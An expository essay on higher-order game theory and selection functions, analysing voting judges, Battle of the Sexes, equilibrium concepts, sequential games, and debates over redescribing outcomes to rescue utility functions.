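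Being closed is necessary but not sufficient for having a utility function over outcomes. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* also gives the example of an agent who wants the outcome closest to the average of those available. From $0, $5 and $10 he takes $5. If $25 is added to the list, the average rises to $10 and he takes $10. His selection function is closed because he treats moves with equal outcomes equally. But no utility function over outcomes can represent his choices, because it would have to rank $5 above $10 for the first choice and $10 above $5 for the second.

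Suppose an outcome records where each of the two strangers in New York ends up. One stranger's selection function can then accept the moves that put both in the same place, or all moves if none do. This function is closed because it depends only on the outcome, and a utility of 1 for meeting and 0 for missing gives the same choices. Hedges and colleagues prefer to write this goal, too, as a kind of fixed point, with the stranger's choice equal to the place where the other one goes. In this form the goal resembles judge 3's, but it doesn't raise the problem with utility functions that hers does.

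### What the proof leaves open

No function assigning numbers to "A wins" and "B wins" makes maximisation agree with judge 3's choices in every context. She can still have a utility function of another kind, and the list of eight voting profiles already provides one. The proof also would not apply to a utility defined on her vote and the winner together, because voting for A and voting for B would then lead to different outcomes.

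Hedges and colleagues are inconsistent about how far their claim goes. The abstract of *Higher-Order Game Theory* gives the voting contest as an example where selection functions can describe the players but utility functions do not exist. The 2014 paper limits the claim to outcomes that record only who wins, which is what the proof supports. In *Higher-Order Decision Theory*, Hedges and colleagues grant that it is "perfectly possible" to model judge 3 with utilities of 1 and 0.

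Their remaining objection is that, to fill in the ones and zeros, an economist has to count the votes in each profile and compare the result with the judge's own vote. With the fixed-point function, the judge makes that comparison instead. Hedges and colleagues call such agents reflexive, and cite the economist Thomas Sargent's account of rational expectations, the idea that people in an economic model should be able to forecast as well as the economist who built it.

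But judge 3 can only make the comparison if she knows her context, which depends on how the other two vote. If all three vote at the same time, she doesn't know it. Hedges and colleagues note that their framework can handle chance by treating outcomes as probability distributions. The fixed-point formula then doesn't apply as written, because a vote can't equal a probability distribution over winners.

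The obvious replacement is to accept the vote that is most likely to be for the winner. Suppose the other two judges each vote for A independently with probability 0.6. If judge 3 votes for A, then A wins unless both of the others vote for B, so she succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If she votes for B, she succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so she should vote for A. This rule is still a selection function and not a utility function over winners, but it now maximises the expected value of the payoffs of 1 and 0 that the fixed-point function was supposed to make unnecessary.

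## Games between players who have such goals

When all three judges vote at once, each judge's context depends on the other two votes, and each judge's vote affects the other two contexts. Hedges and colleagues handle this circularity as Nash did. They take a complete strategy profile, work out the context it creates for each player, and check whether each player finds their move acceptable in that context.

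### Two kinds of equilibrium

A higher-order game consists of an outcome rule and one selection function for each player. The outcome rule describes the situation and the selection functions describe the players, so an analyst can change the situation while keeping the same players, or replace one player while keeping everything else the same. An ordinary game is the special case in which an outcome is a list of payoffs, one per player, and each player's selection function returns the moves that maximise that player's own payoff.

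Let *f* be the outcome rule and *s* a strategy profile in which player *i* makes the move *s*ᵢ. Write *s*[*i* ↦ *x*] for the profile in which player *i* plays *x* instead and everyone else plays as before. Player *i*'s context is then

$$p_i(x) = f(s[i \mapsto x]).$$

In the profile AAB, for example, A wins whichever way judge 3 votes, because the other two both voted for A. Judge 1 faces one vote for A and one for B, so whoever he votes for wins.

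A profile is a selection equilibrium if every player's selection function accepts the move that the player is making:

$$s_i \in \varepsilon_i(p_i) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

A quantifier equilibrium depends on outcomes instead. Each player's quantifier collects the outcomes of that player's acceptable moves, $\overline{\varepsilon}_i(p) = \{p(x) \mid x \in \varepsilon_i(p)\}$, and the profile is a quantifier equilibrium if

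$$f(s) \in \overline{\varepsilon}_i(p_i) \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

A player passes this test if some acceptable move would have led to the outcome that occurred, even if the player made a different move. In their 2014 paper, Hedges and colleagues used the term "generalised Nash equilibrium" for a profile of moves in which every player passes.

Every selection equilibrium is a quantifier equilibrium. If player *i* accepts the move *s*ᵢ, then the quantifier accepts its outcome, *p*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ). This outcome is *f*(*s*), the outcome of the whole profile, because replacing a player's move with the same move changes nothing.

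The converse holds if every player's selection function is closed. Suppose player *i*'s quantifier accepts *f*(*s*). Then some acceptable move *x* satisfies *p*ᵢ(*x*) = *f*(*s*) = *p*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ). Since *x* and *s*ᵢ lead to the same outcome, a closed selection function that accepts *x* must also accept *s*ᵢ.

Maximising gives a closed selection function, so in an ordinary game the two definitions agree. Both reduce to Nash equilibrium, since each player's move maximises that player's payoff given what the others do. Suppose judges 1 and 2 want A to win and judge 3 wants B to win. The equilibria are AAA, AAB and BBB under all three definitions. BBB is an equilibrium even though two judges prefer A, because no judge can change the winner alone.

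A higher-order game may have no equilibrium. In matching pennies, player 1 accepts only the side player 2 has chosen, and player 2 accepts only the opposite of player 1's side, so whatever sides they choose, one of them rejects their own move. Game theorists usually solve this by letting the players randomise, and Nash proved that every finite game with payoffs then has an equilibrium. Hedges and colleagues do not represent randomised moves directly, but they can still use Nash's theorem by translating the selection functions into payoffs.

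### One judge with a favourite

In the original contest, judge 1 wants A to win, while judges 2 and 3 want only to have voted for the winner. The table lists, for each profile, the judges whose selection functions reject the vote they have cast:

| Votes of judges 1, 2, 3 | Winner | Judges who reject their own vote | Selection equilibrium | Quantifier equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A A | A | None | Yes | Yes |
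| A A B | A | 3 | No | Yes |
| A B A | A | 2 | No | Yes |
| A B B | B | None | Yes | Yes |
| B A A | A | None | Yes | Yes |
| B A B | B | 1 and 2 | No | No |
| B B A | B | 1 and 3 | No | No |
| B B B | B | None | Yes | Yes |

In AAB, A wins whatever judge 3 does, so she accepts only a vote for A, but she has voted for B. The profile is therefore not a selection equilibrium. It is still a quantifier equilibrium, because A would also have won if she had voted for A. The quantifier test thus counts judge 3 as satisfied, although she failed at her only goal and could have achieved it by changing her vote.

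ABB is an equilibrium because judges 2 and 3 each hold a deciding vote, so each accepts either vote, and judge 1 is outvoted and can't change the result. In BAB and BBA, judge 1 could make A win by switching, so these profiles fail both tests.

The selection equilibria are the four profiles in which judges 2 and 3 vote the same way. They are also the Nash equilibria of the table of ones and zeros given earlier. Hedges and colleagues did not expect the two kinds of equilibrium to differ, and noticed that they did only after writing a program that checked every profile. They say they had been "misguided by our intuition".

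They call two of the selection equilibria, BAA and BBB, implausible, because judge 1 votes for B although he wants A to win. In both profiles the other two judges agree, so his vote can't change the outcome, and a player who cares only about the outcome accepts either vote. Whether a profile is an equilibrium depends only on how each player's vote does given the others' votes in that profile, not on how it would do if the others voted differently.

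Comparing contexts would rule out these profiles. Judge 1's selection function accepts a vote for A in every context he could face, but accepts a vote for B only when the other two agree. If he is at all unsure how they will vote, he should vote for A. By the same reasoning, if judges 2 and 3 expect him to vote for A, each is certain to back the winner by also voting for A, whereas a vote for B succeeds only if the other votes for B too. That leaves only AAA. This argument is a version of the elimination of weakly dominated strategies. It goes beyond either definition of equilibrium, and its first step relies on judge 1's preference for A.

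### Three judges with the same goal

Now suppose that judge 1 no longer cares who wins and, like the others, wants only to have voted for the winner. Hedges and colleagues compare this panel with one whose members all want to be in the minority, and they call a judge of that kind a "punk". A punk's selection function accepts the votes that are not fixed points:

$$\varepsilon(p) = \begin{cases} \{x \in X \mid p(x) \ne x\} & \text{if there is such an } x,\\ X & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

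As with the fixed-point function, the second line covers contexts in which the judge can't succeed. The entries below are again the judges who reject their own vote:

| Votes of judges 1, 2, 3 | Winner | All want to back the winner | All want to be in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A | A | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| A A B | A | 3 | None |
| A B A | A | 2 | None |
| A B B | B | 1 | None |
| B A A | A | 1 | None |
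| B A B | B | 2 | None |
| B B A | B | 3 | None |
| B B B | B | None | 1, 2 and 3 |

When all three want to back the winner, the only selection equilibria are AAA and BBB. In every other profile one judge is in the minority and would have done better by joining the other two.

For the punks, the selection equilibria are instead the six split votes. In AAB, judge 3 succeeds and judges 1 and 2 fail. If judge 1 switched to B, he would still be in the majority, now with judge 3. Since neither vote gives him what he wants, his selection function accepts both. Players can therefore fail in a selection equilibrium, as long as none of those who fail could have succeeded by changing only their own move.

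For both panels, all eight profiles are quantifier equilibria. This is because, with two contestants, the quantifier of a judge who wants to back the winner accepts every outcome she could bring about, and the actual outcome is always one of these.

A punk's quantifier is the same. If A wins however he votes, he accepts only a vote for B, but A still wins. If his vote decides the contest, he can't be in the minority, so he accepts both votes and hence both outcomes. The acceptable outcomes are therefore the same whether a player wants to agree with the majority, wants to disagree with it, or has no goal at all.

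Suppose each judge wants to vote for the winner, the contestant with the most votes wins, and a fixed order breaks ties. Every profile is then a quantifier equilibrium, however many judges and contestants there are. If a judge votes for one contestant and another wins, the winner would also have won with her vote. So any outcome she can bring about is also the outcome of some vote for the winner, and her quantifier accepts it. Hedges and colleagues conclude that selection equilibrium is the appropriate notion when selection functions are not closed.

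Selection equilibrium still gives the judges no way to choose between AAA and BBB. Like the two meeting places in New York, the two contestants are interchangeable under the rules and the players' goals. If each judge tossed a coin, all three would vote the same way only a quarter of the time.

### Two goals in one player

A player may want to coordinate and also care about where. The standard example is Battle of the Sexes, in which a wife prefers the ballet and a husband prefers football, but both would rather be together than apart. Hedges and colleagues use these payoffs, with the wife's first:

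| | Husband: ballet | Husband: football |
|---|---|---|
| **Wife: ballet** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Wife: football** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

They then describe the same couple without numbers. An outcome now records where each of them ends up, and each player's selection function combines two simpler ones. "Be together" accepts the moves that put them in the same place. "Be at my event" accepts the moves that put the player at his or her favourite event. The combined function accepts the moves that satisfy both goals. If there are none, it accepts every move that satisfies "be together".

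Suppose both choose the ballet. The wife accepts her move because it satisfies both of her goals. The husband cannot satisfy both of his, because he would have to watch football alone. Being together takes priority, so he also accepts his move, and the profile is a selection equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the profile in which both choose football is also a selection equilibrium. If they choose different events, each rejects his or her own move, because each could join the other by switching. The selection equilibria are therefore the two Nash equilibria of the payoff table.

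In this game the second goal never affects anyone's choice. Whichever event the husband goes to, only one of the wife's moves takes her to him, so the goal "be together" already determines which move she accepts. The couple play exactly as the strangers in New York would, with the ballet and the football match as the two meeting places.

### Changing the rules

The second goal starts to matter when the rules change. Hedges and colleagues suppose the couple have agreed that if the husband goes to the football match and his wife isn't there, he has to leave and join her at the ballet. In the model, only the outcome rule changes. It now maps the choices (ballet, football) to the outcome in which both are at the ballet. The two selection functions stay the same.

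The paper doesn't work out the new equilibria, but they are easy to find. If the husband chooses football, both of his wife's moves satisfy "be together", so she decides by her second goal and accepts only the ballet. Football together is therefore no longer an equilibrium. If she chooses the ballet, he ends up there with her whatever he does, so he accepts both of his moves. The selection equilibria, with the wife's move listed first, are now (ballet, ballet) and (ballet, football), and both put the couple at the ballet. The agreement guarantees the wife company, but it leaves no equilibrium in which the husband watches football with her.

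Hedges and colleagues see an advantage in the players' descriptions staying the same after such a change, while the payoffs attached to each strategy profile need recalculating. In this example, however, a utility function over outcomes would stay the same too. If the wife assigns 3 to being together at the ballet, 2 to being together at football, 1 to the ballet alone and 0 to football alone, those numbers apply under any rule about who ends up where. The new rule changes the payoff of (ballet, football) from 1 to 3 for her and from 1 to 2 for him, because it changes the outcome of that profile. The resulting Nash equilibria are the same two profiles.

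The advantage is more substantial for the judges, because no utility function over the two possible winners represents their goal. Suppose all three still want to have voted for the winner, but the contestant with fewer votes now wins. In AAA, B wins with no votes. Each judge has backed the loser and could have backed the winner by switching to B. In AAB, B wins with one vote, so judge 3 has succeeded. Judge 1 has failed, but if he switched, B would have two votes and A would win, so he accepts his vote. The selection equilibria are now the six split votes instead of the unanimous ones. An economist who had assigned each judge a payoff in each profile would have to work out those payoffs again, but the fixed-point function needs no change.

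### What the couple's selection functions leave out

In the payoff table, the wife prefers being at the ballet alone (1) to being at the football match alone (0). The selection functions drop this ranking because they treat all outcomes in which the two are apart as equal failures to be together. This makes no difference when she can always join her husband. But if he avoids her by always going to the other event, no move satisfies "be together", so her combined function returns the empty set, even though the payoffs clearly favour the ballet. One could fix this by adding a third step in which a player who can't be with the other goes to his or her own favourite event.

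Giving one goal priority over another also rules out trading one for the other. Hedges and colleagues extend the game by adding the cinema as a third option and changing some of the payoffs. The wife now gets 2 from going to the ballet while her husband is at football, and also 2 from joining him at football. He gets 2 from going to football without her and 2 from joining her at the ballet. Neither gains by switching, so going to separate events is a Nash equilibrium. It would not be a selection equilibrium for a couple who put being together first.

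Uncertainty raises a similar problem. In the original payoff table, suppose the wife thinks her husband will choose football with probability *q*. The ballet gives her an expected payoff of 3(1 − *q*) + *q* = 3 − 2*q*, and football gives her 2*q*, so she should choose football only if *q* is above three quarters. If she cared only about the chance of being together, she would choose football whenever *q* was above one half. The payoffs determine how much risk of missing her husband she would take to see the ballet, which the two qualitative goals and their order of priority leave unspecified.

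Hedges and colleagues expect their method to be most useful for players with many aims, such as immediate profit, long-term profit, fairness and the environment. An analyst could write a selection function for each aim and then combine the functions. But the rule for combining them would have to specify what happens when aims conflict, and strict priority will often be the wrong rule.

### Players who move in turn

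The judges and the couple chose simultaneously. If players move one after another and see what has happened so far, a strategy has to specify a reply to every possible earlier move. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a profile of such strategies in which every player's choice is acceptable after every possible sequence of earlier moves, including sequences that don't occur. In a finite game, one can find such an equilibrium by backward induction, starting with the last player and working back to the first.

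The product of selection functions, the proof-theoretic tool mentioned earlier, carries out this procedure. Suppose player 1 chooses *x* by a selection function ε, player 2 sees *x* and chooses *y* by a selection function δ, and each function returns exactly one move. Player 2's reply to *x* is

$$r(x) = \delta(y \mapsto f(x,y)).$$

Player 1 takes these replies into account and chooses

$$a = \varepsilon(x \mapsto f(x, r(x))).$$

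The product returns the play (*a*, *r*(*a*)). If each function picks a move that maximises its player's payoff, this is the play of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2018), in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions*, point out that the result extends to games with infinitely many rounds if the outcome rule is continuous, although textbooks often state that backward induction cannot work in such games.

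The method has a problem when selection functions return sets of moves, as they do for the judges. Suppose the judges vote openly and in turn, all three want to back the winner, and judge 1 has voted for A. If judge 2 also votes for A, then A has won and judge 3 accepts only A. If judge 2 votes for B, judge 3's vote decides the contest, so she accepts either vote.

The rest of the contest has two subgame-perfect plays, one in which judges 2 and 3 both vote for A and one in which they both vote for B. The second is possible if judge 3 would respond to a vote for B with another vote for B, because the winner is then whichever option judge 2 votes for. No subgame-perfect equilibrium has judge 2 voting for B and judge 3 voting for A, because judge 2 would vote for A if judge 3 were going to reply to B with A.

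To apply the product here, we need a single outcome for each of judge 2's votes. His vote for B could lead to either contestant winning, so the product has to merge these two outcomes into one by a fixed operation. With only two outcomes there are two possibilities:

| Merge "A wins" and "B wins" into | Votes judge 2 accepts | Plays the product returns | Compared with the subgame-perfect plays AA and BB |
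|---|---|---|---|
| "A wins" | A | AA | BB is missing |
| "B wins" | A and B | AA, BB, BA | BA is extra |

Bolt and colleagues prove that this failure is general. Suppose that, for some first player, the product returns exactly the subgame-perfect plays against every possible second player and under every outcome rule. Then that first player must accept the same moves in every context, and so has no preferences about outcomes. The theorem concerns the set of all subgame-perfect plays, so it does not affect the earlier result that single-valued maximising functions yield one of them.

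This happens because a player who is indifferent between two replies may break the tie in a way that matters to an earlier player. If tie-breaking never matters to an earlier player, and the first player's selection function satisfies two further conditions, the product returns exactly the subgame-perfect plays. But a judge who wants to back the winner is indifferent whenever her vote decides the contest, and in the example, how she breaks the tie can determine which votes an earlier judge accepts.

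Bolt and colleagues also show that when the two conditions hold, the product returns the plays in which each move is acceptable on some hypothesis about how later players will choose among their acceptable replies. The hypothesis need not be true. For example, judge 2 might vote for B in the hope that judge 3 will follow him, and judge 3 might then vote for A. To meet the conditions for players who maximise payoffs, Bolt and colleagues keep the whole set of payoffs that a move might lead to, instead of merging them into one number. They let a player reject a move only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of another move. The product then gives the plays that survive repeated removal of strictly dominated strategies, a standard but weaker solution concept.

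A further extension covers games in which the available moves depend on earlier ones, as in tic-tac-toe, where a player can't use a square that is already taken. Escardó and Oliva (2023), in *Higher-order games with dependent types*, represent such a game as a tree and attach a quantifier to each position. In tic-tac-toe, the possible outcomes are −1, 0 and 1, and the first player's quantifier takes the minimum while the second player's takes the maximum. Anti-tic-tac-toe, where players try to avoid three in a row, has the same tree and outcome rule, and only the quantifiers are swapped. Optimal play leads to a draw in both games.

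The same framework can describe a puzzle with only one player, such as placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none can capture another. The outcome is true or false, and every position has the logical quantifier "there is", which returns true if some move leads to success. Escardó and Oliva prove that any optimal strategy leads to the game's optimal outcome, and have checked the proof by computer in the programming language Agda. However, their games describe each goal by a quantifier that returns one outcome. If the outcome records only who wins a vote, such a quantifier can't represent the goal of having voted for the winner, for the same reason as before.

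### Approximate equilibria and programming

An exact equilibrium can be hard to find, and an analyst may not know the payoffs precisely. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Compositional Approximation in Game Theory* (Ghani, 2025) therefore defines a move as nearly acceptable if it is exactly acceptable in some context whose outcomes all differ from the real ones by at most a fixed tolerance. Suppose two moves are worth 10 and 9 and the tolerance is 0.5. Lowering the 10 to 9.5 and raising the 9 to 9.5 makes the moves equally good, so both are nearly acceptable to a maximiser. A nearly acceptable move can thus fall short of the best by up to twice the tolerance.

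For simultaneous games with finitely many moves, Ghani proves that a profile is an approximate equilibrium exactly when each player's move is nearly acceptable to that player, given the others' moves. An analyst can therefore approximate a large game one player at a time. The result is weaker for open games, which are pieces of games that one can join in sequence. An approximate equilibrium of the combined game always consists of approximate equilibria of its parts, but Ghani doubts that one can prove the converse.

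The definition requires a distance between outcomes, which makes it less useful for all-or-nothing goals. Suppose the distance between "A wins" and "B wins" is 1. If the tolerance is less than 1, no other context is close enough to count, so judge 3 accepts exactly the votes she accepted before. If it is 1 or more, every context counts, and she accepts every vote. Approximation would be informative only if outcomes were more finely graded, for example if they were each contestant's probability of winning.

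Selection functions have also returned to computer science as a way of writing programs. The selection monad is a set of rules for chaining selection functions together, so that an earlier choice can take account of later ones. Martín Abadi and Gordon Plotkin used it to model a programming language with a built-in operation that always chose the option with the smallest loss. The best option is often too difficult to find in applications such as machine learning and game-playing, so Plotkin and Xie (2025), in *Handling the Selection Monad*, let programmers supply their own rule for choosing.

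In one of Plotkin and Xie's examples, a program has to choose between true, which would lead to a loss of 2, and false, which would lead to a loss of 4. The programmer's rule takes a function from choices to losses, compares the two losses and picks true. This function plays the same role as a context, with losses as the outcomes, and a programmer could replace the comparison with a different rule. Plotkin and Xie provide a Haskell library that works this way. But the losses in their model language are real numbers that the program adds up as it runs, so to include judge 3, a programmer would first have to express backing the loser as a numerical loss.

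## Whether a finer description of outcomes restores the utility function

Judge 3's goal is easy to write as a number if the number can depend on her vote as well as on the winner. Let *x* be her vote and *r* the winner, and define

$$u(x,r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x = r,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In a context *p*, a vote for *x* leads to the pair (*x*, *p*(*x*)), so she gets 1 exactly when *p*(*x*) = *x*. If the context has fixed points, those votes maximise *u*. If it has none, every vote gives her 0, so all votes are equally good. The fixed-point function selects the same votes, by convention in the second case. The argument doesn't depend on majority rule or the number of contestants, so the single function *u* reproduces her choices in every context.

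This is an example of redescription, which means describing outcomes in more detail so that a utility function over them fits the choices again. The earlier proof that judge 3 has no utility function relied on two votes leading to the same outcome, "A wins". After the redescription, "A wins and I voted for A" and "A wins and I voted for B" are different outcomes, and *u* can rank one above the other.

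In Keynes's newspaper competition, a reader who picks the popular faces gets a prize, so an ordinary utility function over prizes represents what he wants without a finer description of outcomes. The difficulty arose only because the simplified contest has no prize and its list of outcomes leaves out the votes.

### Whether payoffs must be reworked for each game

Hedges and colleagues considered two ways to assign payoffs to judges 2 and 3. An analyst could redefine the outcomes, but they object that this changes the outcome rule for every player. The analyst could instead keep the outcomes and fill in the payoffs by hand, but this loses the compact description of the judge, and the analyst must repeat the work for each new game.

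They are right about tables filled in by hand, but the function *u* stays the same when the rules change. In any game with outcome rule *f*, her payoff from a strategy profile *s* is

$$\pi_3(s) = u(s_3, f(s)),$$

and a computer can work this out for every profile once it has *f* and *u*. The analyst changes *f* when the rules change and *u* when the judge changes, which is the same separation that Hedges and colleagues claim as an advantage of selection functions.

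The objection to redefining the outcomes is also weaker than it sounds. The new outcome rule lists everyone's votes next to the winner. Judge 1 cares only about who wins, so his utility function doesn't depend on the votes. One can write the new rule without knowing anything about the players' goals, and only has to write it once.

*Higher-Order Decision Theory* adds that utility functions hide the resemblance between meeting someone and backing the winner, which is visible in the fixed-point form of the two goals. Although the resemblance is hard to see in a table of ones and zeros, it is easy to see in the rule that produces the table, which in both cases is "1 if the two things match, 0 if they don't".

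The same paper discusses a person who stays honest unless some dishonest act would bring in more than a threshold *T*, and who then takes the largest sum available, however earned. Hedges and colleagues point out that removing dishonest acts from the list of options is not enough to represent this person. A utility function over acts and sums can do so. If no sum is negative, the utility of an honest act can be the sum it earns. The utility of a dishonest act is its sum if that is above *T*, and −1 otherwise. Maximising this function leads to the same choices as long as an honest act is always available.

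### The second most expensive wine

Adding the move to the outcome is not always enough. Hedges and colleagues' example of a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine shows why. Suppose he visits a restaurant twice and finds these prices:

| | Wine 1 | Wine 2 | Wine 3 | He orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 25 | 20 | 15 | Wine 2 |
| Second visit | 10 | 20 | 15 | Wine 3 |

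Wine 2 costs 20 and wine 3 costs 15 on both visits. Only the price of wine 1 changes, and he doesn't order that wine either time. No utility function over wines and prices can explain both orders, because the first requires *u*(wine 2, 20) > *u*(wine 3, 15) and the second requires the reverse.

The person who goes to the beach with the most highways has the same problem. If highway 1 leads to the first beach, highways 2 and 3 to the second, and highways 4, 5 and 6 to the third, she accepts highway 4 and rejects highway 1. If engineers then reroute highways 5 and 6 to the first beach, she accepts highway 1 and rejects highway 4, although both still lead where they did before.

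A utility function over moves and outcomes therefore restricts how a player can compare two moves. The comparison can depend on those moves and on what each would lead to, but not on what any other move would lead to. More generally, the player's choices must not form a cycle, in which each move-outcome pair is at least as acceptable as the next, the last is at least as acceptable as the first, and at least one of these preferences is strict. The diner's two orders form such a cycle, of length two. With finitely many moves and outcomes, a suitable utility function exists whenever the choices form no cycle.

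To represent him, the utility has to depend on the whole context. If a selection function ε always accepts at least one move, we can define *U*(*x*, *p*) as 1 when ε accepts *x* in context *p* and 0 when it doesn't. Maximising *U* then gives back exactly the moves that ε accepts. A utility can thus depend on three different amounts of information:

| Utility depends on | Formula | Can represent | Cannot represent |
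|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | *U*(*p*(*x*)) | Judge 1, who wants A to win | Judge 3, who wants to back the winner |
| The move and its outcome | *U*(*x*, *p*(*x*)) | Judge 3 | The diner |
| The move and the whole context | *U*(*x*, *p*) | The diner | Nobody who always accepts some move |

The diner's outcomes can also be described more naturally, by the wine's price rank instead of the wine and its price. The second most expensive wine then has utility 1 and any other has utility 0, whatever the list. The whole list of prices is still needed, but only to find the wine's rank.

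Hedges and colleagues accept that one can redefine the diner's preferences in this way. They object that the utility function gives a different causal account of his behaviour, in which he chooses the wine by rational maximisation. A selection function leaves open whether he is following a habit or has worked out that the second most expensive wine is a sensible choice. But a utility function doesn't have to be a causal account, and if it only records which wine he accepts, it is compatible with habit too.

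### Turning selection functions into payoffs

In their 2014 paper, Hedges and colleagues use ones and zeros of this kind to turn any higher-order game into an ordinary game with payoffs. Each player keeps the same moves, and player *i*'s payoff from the profile *s* is

$$\pi_i(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i \in \varepsilon_i(p_i),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where *p*ᵢ is the player's context in that profile. They prove that if every selection function always accepts at least one move, the pure Nash equilibria of the new game are exactly the selection equilibria of the original one.

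In a selection equilibrium, every player's move is acceptable, so everyone gets 1. Nobody can get more than that, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. In a profile that is not a selection equilibrium, some player *i* makes an unacceptable move and gets 0. Since ε*ᵢ* always accepts something, there is another move *x* that it accepts in the context *p*ᵢ. The context depends only on what the other players do, so *x* is still acceptable after player *i* switches to it. Player *i* then gets 1 instead of 0, so the original profile is not a Nash equilibrium.

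These payoffs are not the same as the ones and zeros in the first table of the judges' votes, which recorded whether each judge got what he or she wanted. The two sets agree for judges 2 and 3, but they differ for judge 1, who wants A to win:

| Votes of judges 1, 2, 3 | Winner | Did judge 1 get the winner he wanted? | Was judge 1's vote acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A | A | 1 | 1 |
| A A B | A | 1 | 1 |
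| A B A | A | 1 | 1 |
| A B B | B | 0 | 1 |
| B A A | A | 1 | 1 |
| B A B | B | 0 | 0 |
| B B A | B | 0 | 0 |
| B B B | B | 0 | 1 |

The columns differ in ABB and BBB, where judge 1 is outvoted and so accepts either vote. Hedges and colleagues print the payoffs based on success and refer to them when explaining the method based on acceptability, so the two sets of payoffs are easy to confuse. Both have the same four pure equilibria.

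The theorem's payoffs no longer show who is better off. In BBB all three judges get 1, even though B won and judge 1 wanted A to win. Likewise, when all three judges want to be in the minority, each gets 1 in AAB, although only judge 3 has succeeded. Every pure equilibrium gives every player 1, so the payoffs can't show that one equilibrium is better than another.

Suppose a meeting at Grand Central is worth 2 to each of the strangers in New York, and a meeting at the Empire State Building is worth 1. Both meetings are equilibria, so the theorem replaces each payoff with 1. This removes the only information in the payoffs that favoured Grand Central and restores the original game, in which the two places were interchangeable.

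### What the translation adds when players randomise

Hedges and colleagues also use the translation to let players randomise. In one example, judge 1 wants A to win, judge 2 wants B to win and judge 3 wants to back the winner. If judges 1 and 2 vote for their favourites, judge 3's vote decides the contest and she succeeds either way. One would therefore expect equilibria in which she randomises with any probabilities she likes, and the translated game has them.

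But a selection function only specifies which moves are acceptable in a known context, not how to compare moves when the context is uncertain. With the theorem's payoffs, a move's expected payoff is the probability that it is acceptable, so the translated game adds the assumption that players maximise this probability.

The assumption is natural for judge 3, but it changes one of the equilibria for the couple choosing between ballet and football. With their original payoffs, each goes to their own favourite event with probability ¾ in one equilibrium, so they meet with probability ¾ × ¼ + ¼ × ¾ = ⅜. If we treat them as payoff maximisers and apply the translation, each gets 1 for being together and 0 for being apart. In the corresponding equilibrium, each tosses a fair coin, and they meet half the time. The translation keeps the pure equilibria but loses the strength of the couple's preferences,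 which had determined how they randomised.

### Cake, tea and the menu

Economists argued about redescription long before anyone applied selection functions to economics. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses two examples that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1993. In the first, a guest offered a small, a medium and a large piece of cake takes the medium one, but takes the small one when only the small and medium pieces are available. In the second, someone would rather have tea at an acquaintance's home than stay away, but stays away when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

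Both people violate the contraction property, which Sen called property α. It requires that an option chosen from a long list should still be chosen from any shorter list that includes it. Anyone who maximises a utility function over pieces of cake satisfies this property, because the best piece on a long list is still the best when other pieces are taken away. Sen's guest never takes the largest piece, out of politeness. This is formally the same as the diner's rule, with sizes in place of prices.

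Economists call such choices menu-dependent, because the options on offer affect how the person compares any two of them. The menu determines which piece it would be polite for the guest to take, while it gives the person invited to tea information about the acquaintance's way of life.

Describing the outcomes more finely removes both violations. The guest's outcomes can include the pieces left for other people, so taking the small piece and leaving only the medium one differs from taking the small piece and leaving both the medium and the large. The person offered tea can distinguish "tea where only tea is offered" from "tea where cocaine is also offered". In each case, the short menu is no longer part of the long one, so the contraction property doesn't apply.

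Sen was wary of treating such constructions as preferences. As Hedges and colleagues report, he described two ways to model someone who avoids certain actions on principle. One lowers the value of outcomes reached by those actions, and the other rules the actions out first and then maximises over the rest. In his examples, both methods lead to the same choices. But someone who follows a moral rule may end up with an outcome he doesn't desire at all, and Sen thought an account of such behaviour needed more than "the establishment of formal equivalences". The polite guest may still want the largest piece of cake while taking the next-to-largest. A utility function that ranks the largest piece lower predicts the choice but is a poor guide to what the guest would enjoy.

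This doubt applies less to judge 3. She wants to have backed the winner, so a higher number for succeeding corresponds to an actual desire rather than to a rule that stops her from getting what she wants.

Hedges and colleagues add that an analyst would have to rewrite the "as if" preferences whenever the social norms changed. But their own model of an honest person would have to be rewritten too, because its selection function has to specify which actions are honest, and that depends on the norms.

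### Which differences between outcomes may count

If any difference between two outcomes is allowed to matter, redescribing the outcomes can remove any inconsistency. John Broome made this objection in *Weighing Goods* (1991) with the example of Maurice. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) examines the example in detail. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but he would choose mountaineering over staying at home. His preferences are intransitive because they form a cycle.

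Maurice can defend his preferences by treating "staying at home" as two outcomes. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, but staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. He then ranks the four outcomes without a cycle. From best to worst, they are home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

Broome's worry is that anyone can do this. Whenever a set of choices forms a cycle, one can divide an outcome according to what else was available and the cycle disappears. Transitivity would then no longer rule out any choices. He proposed two possible remedies:

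- Treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- Let people divide outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between two outcomes when no difference between them justifies a preference.

Either remedy requires a view about which preferences are reasonable in themselves. Broome was arguing against the moderate Humean, who follows David Hume in thinking that reason doesn't condemn any single preference, but who still requires a person's preferences to be consistent with each other. A moderate Humean therefore cannot accept either remedy. Broome concluded that the moderate Humean has to allow any pattern of choices, because the consistency requirement then excludes nothing.

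The philosopher James Dreier replied that we can ask Maurice. If he cares whether staying at home means turning down mountaineering, the two ways of staying at home are different for him and his preferences are rational. If he hasn't noticed the cycle, or has noticed it and doesn't care, his preferences are irrational. This test limits redescription without requiring us to judge whether Maurice's concern is sensible.

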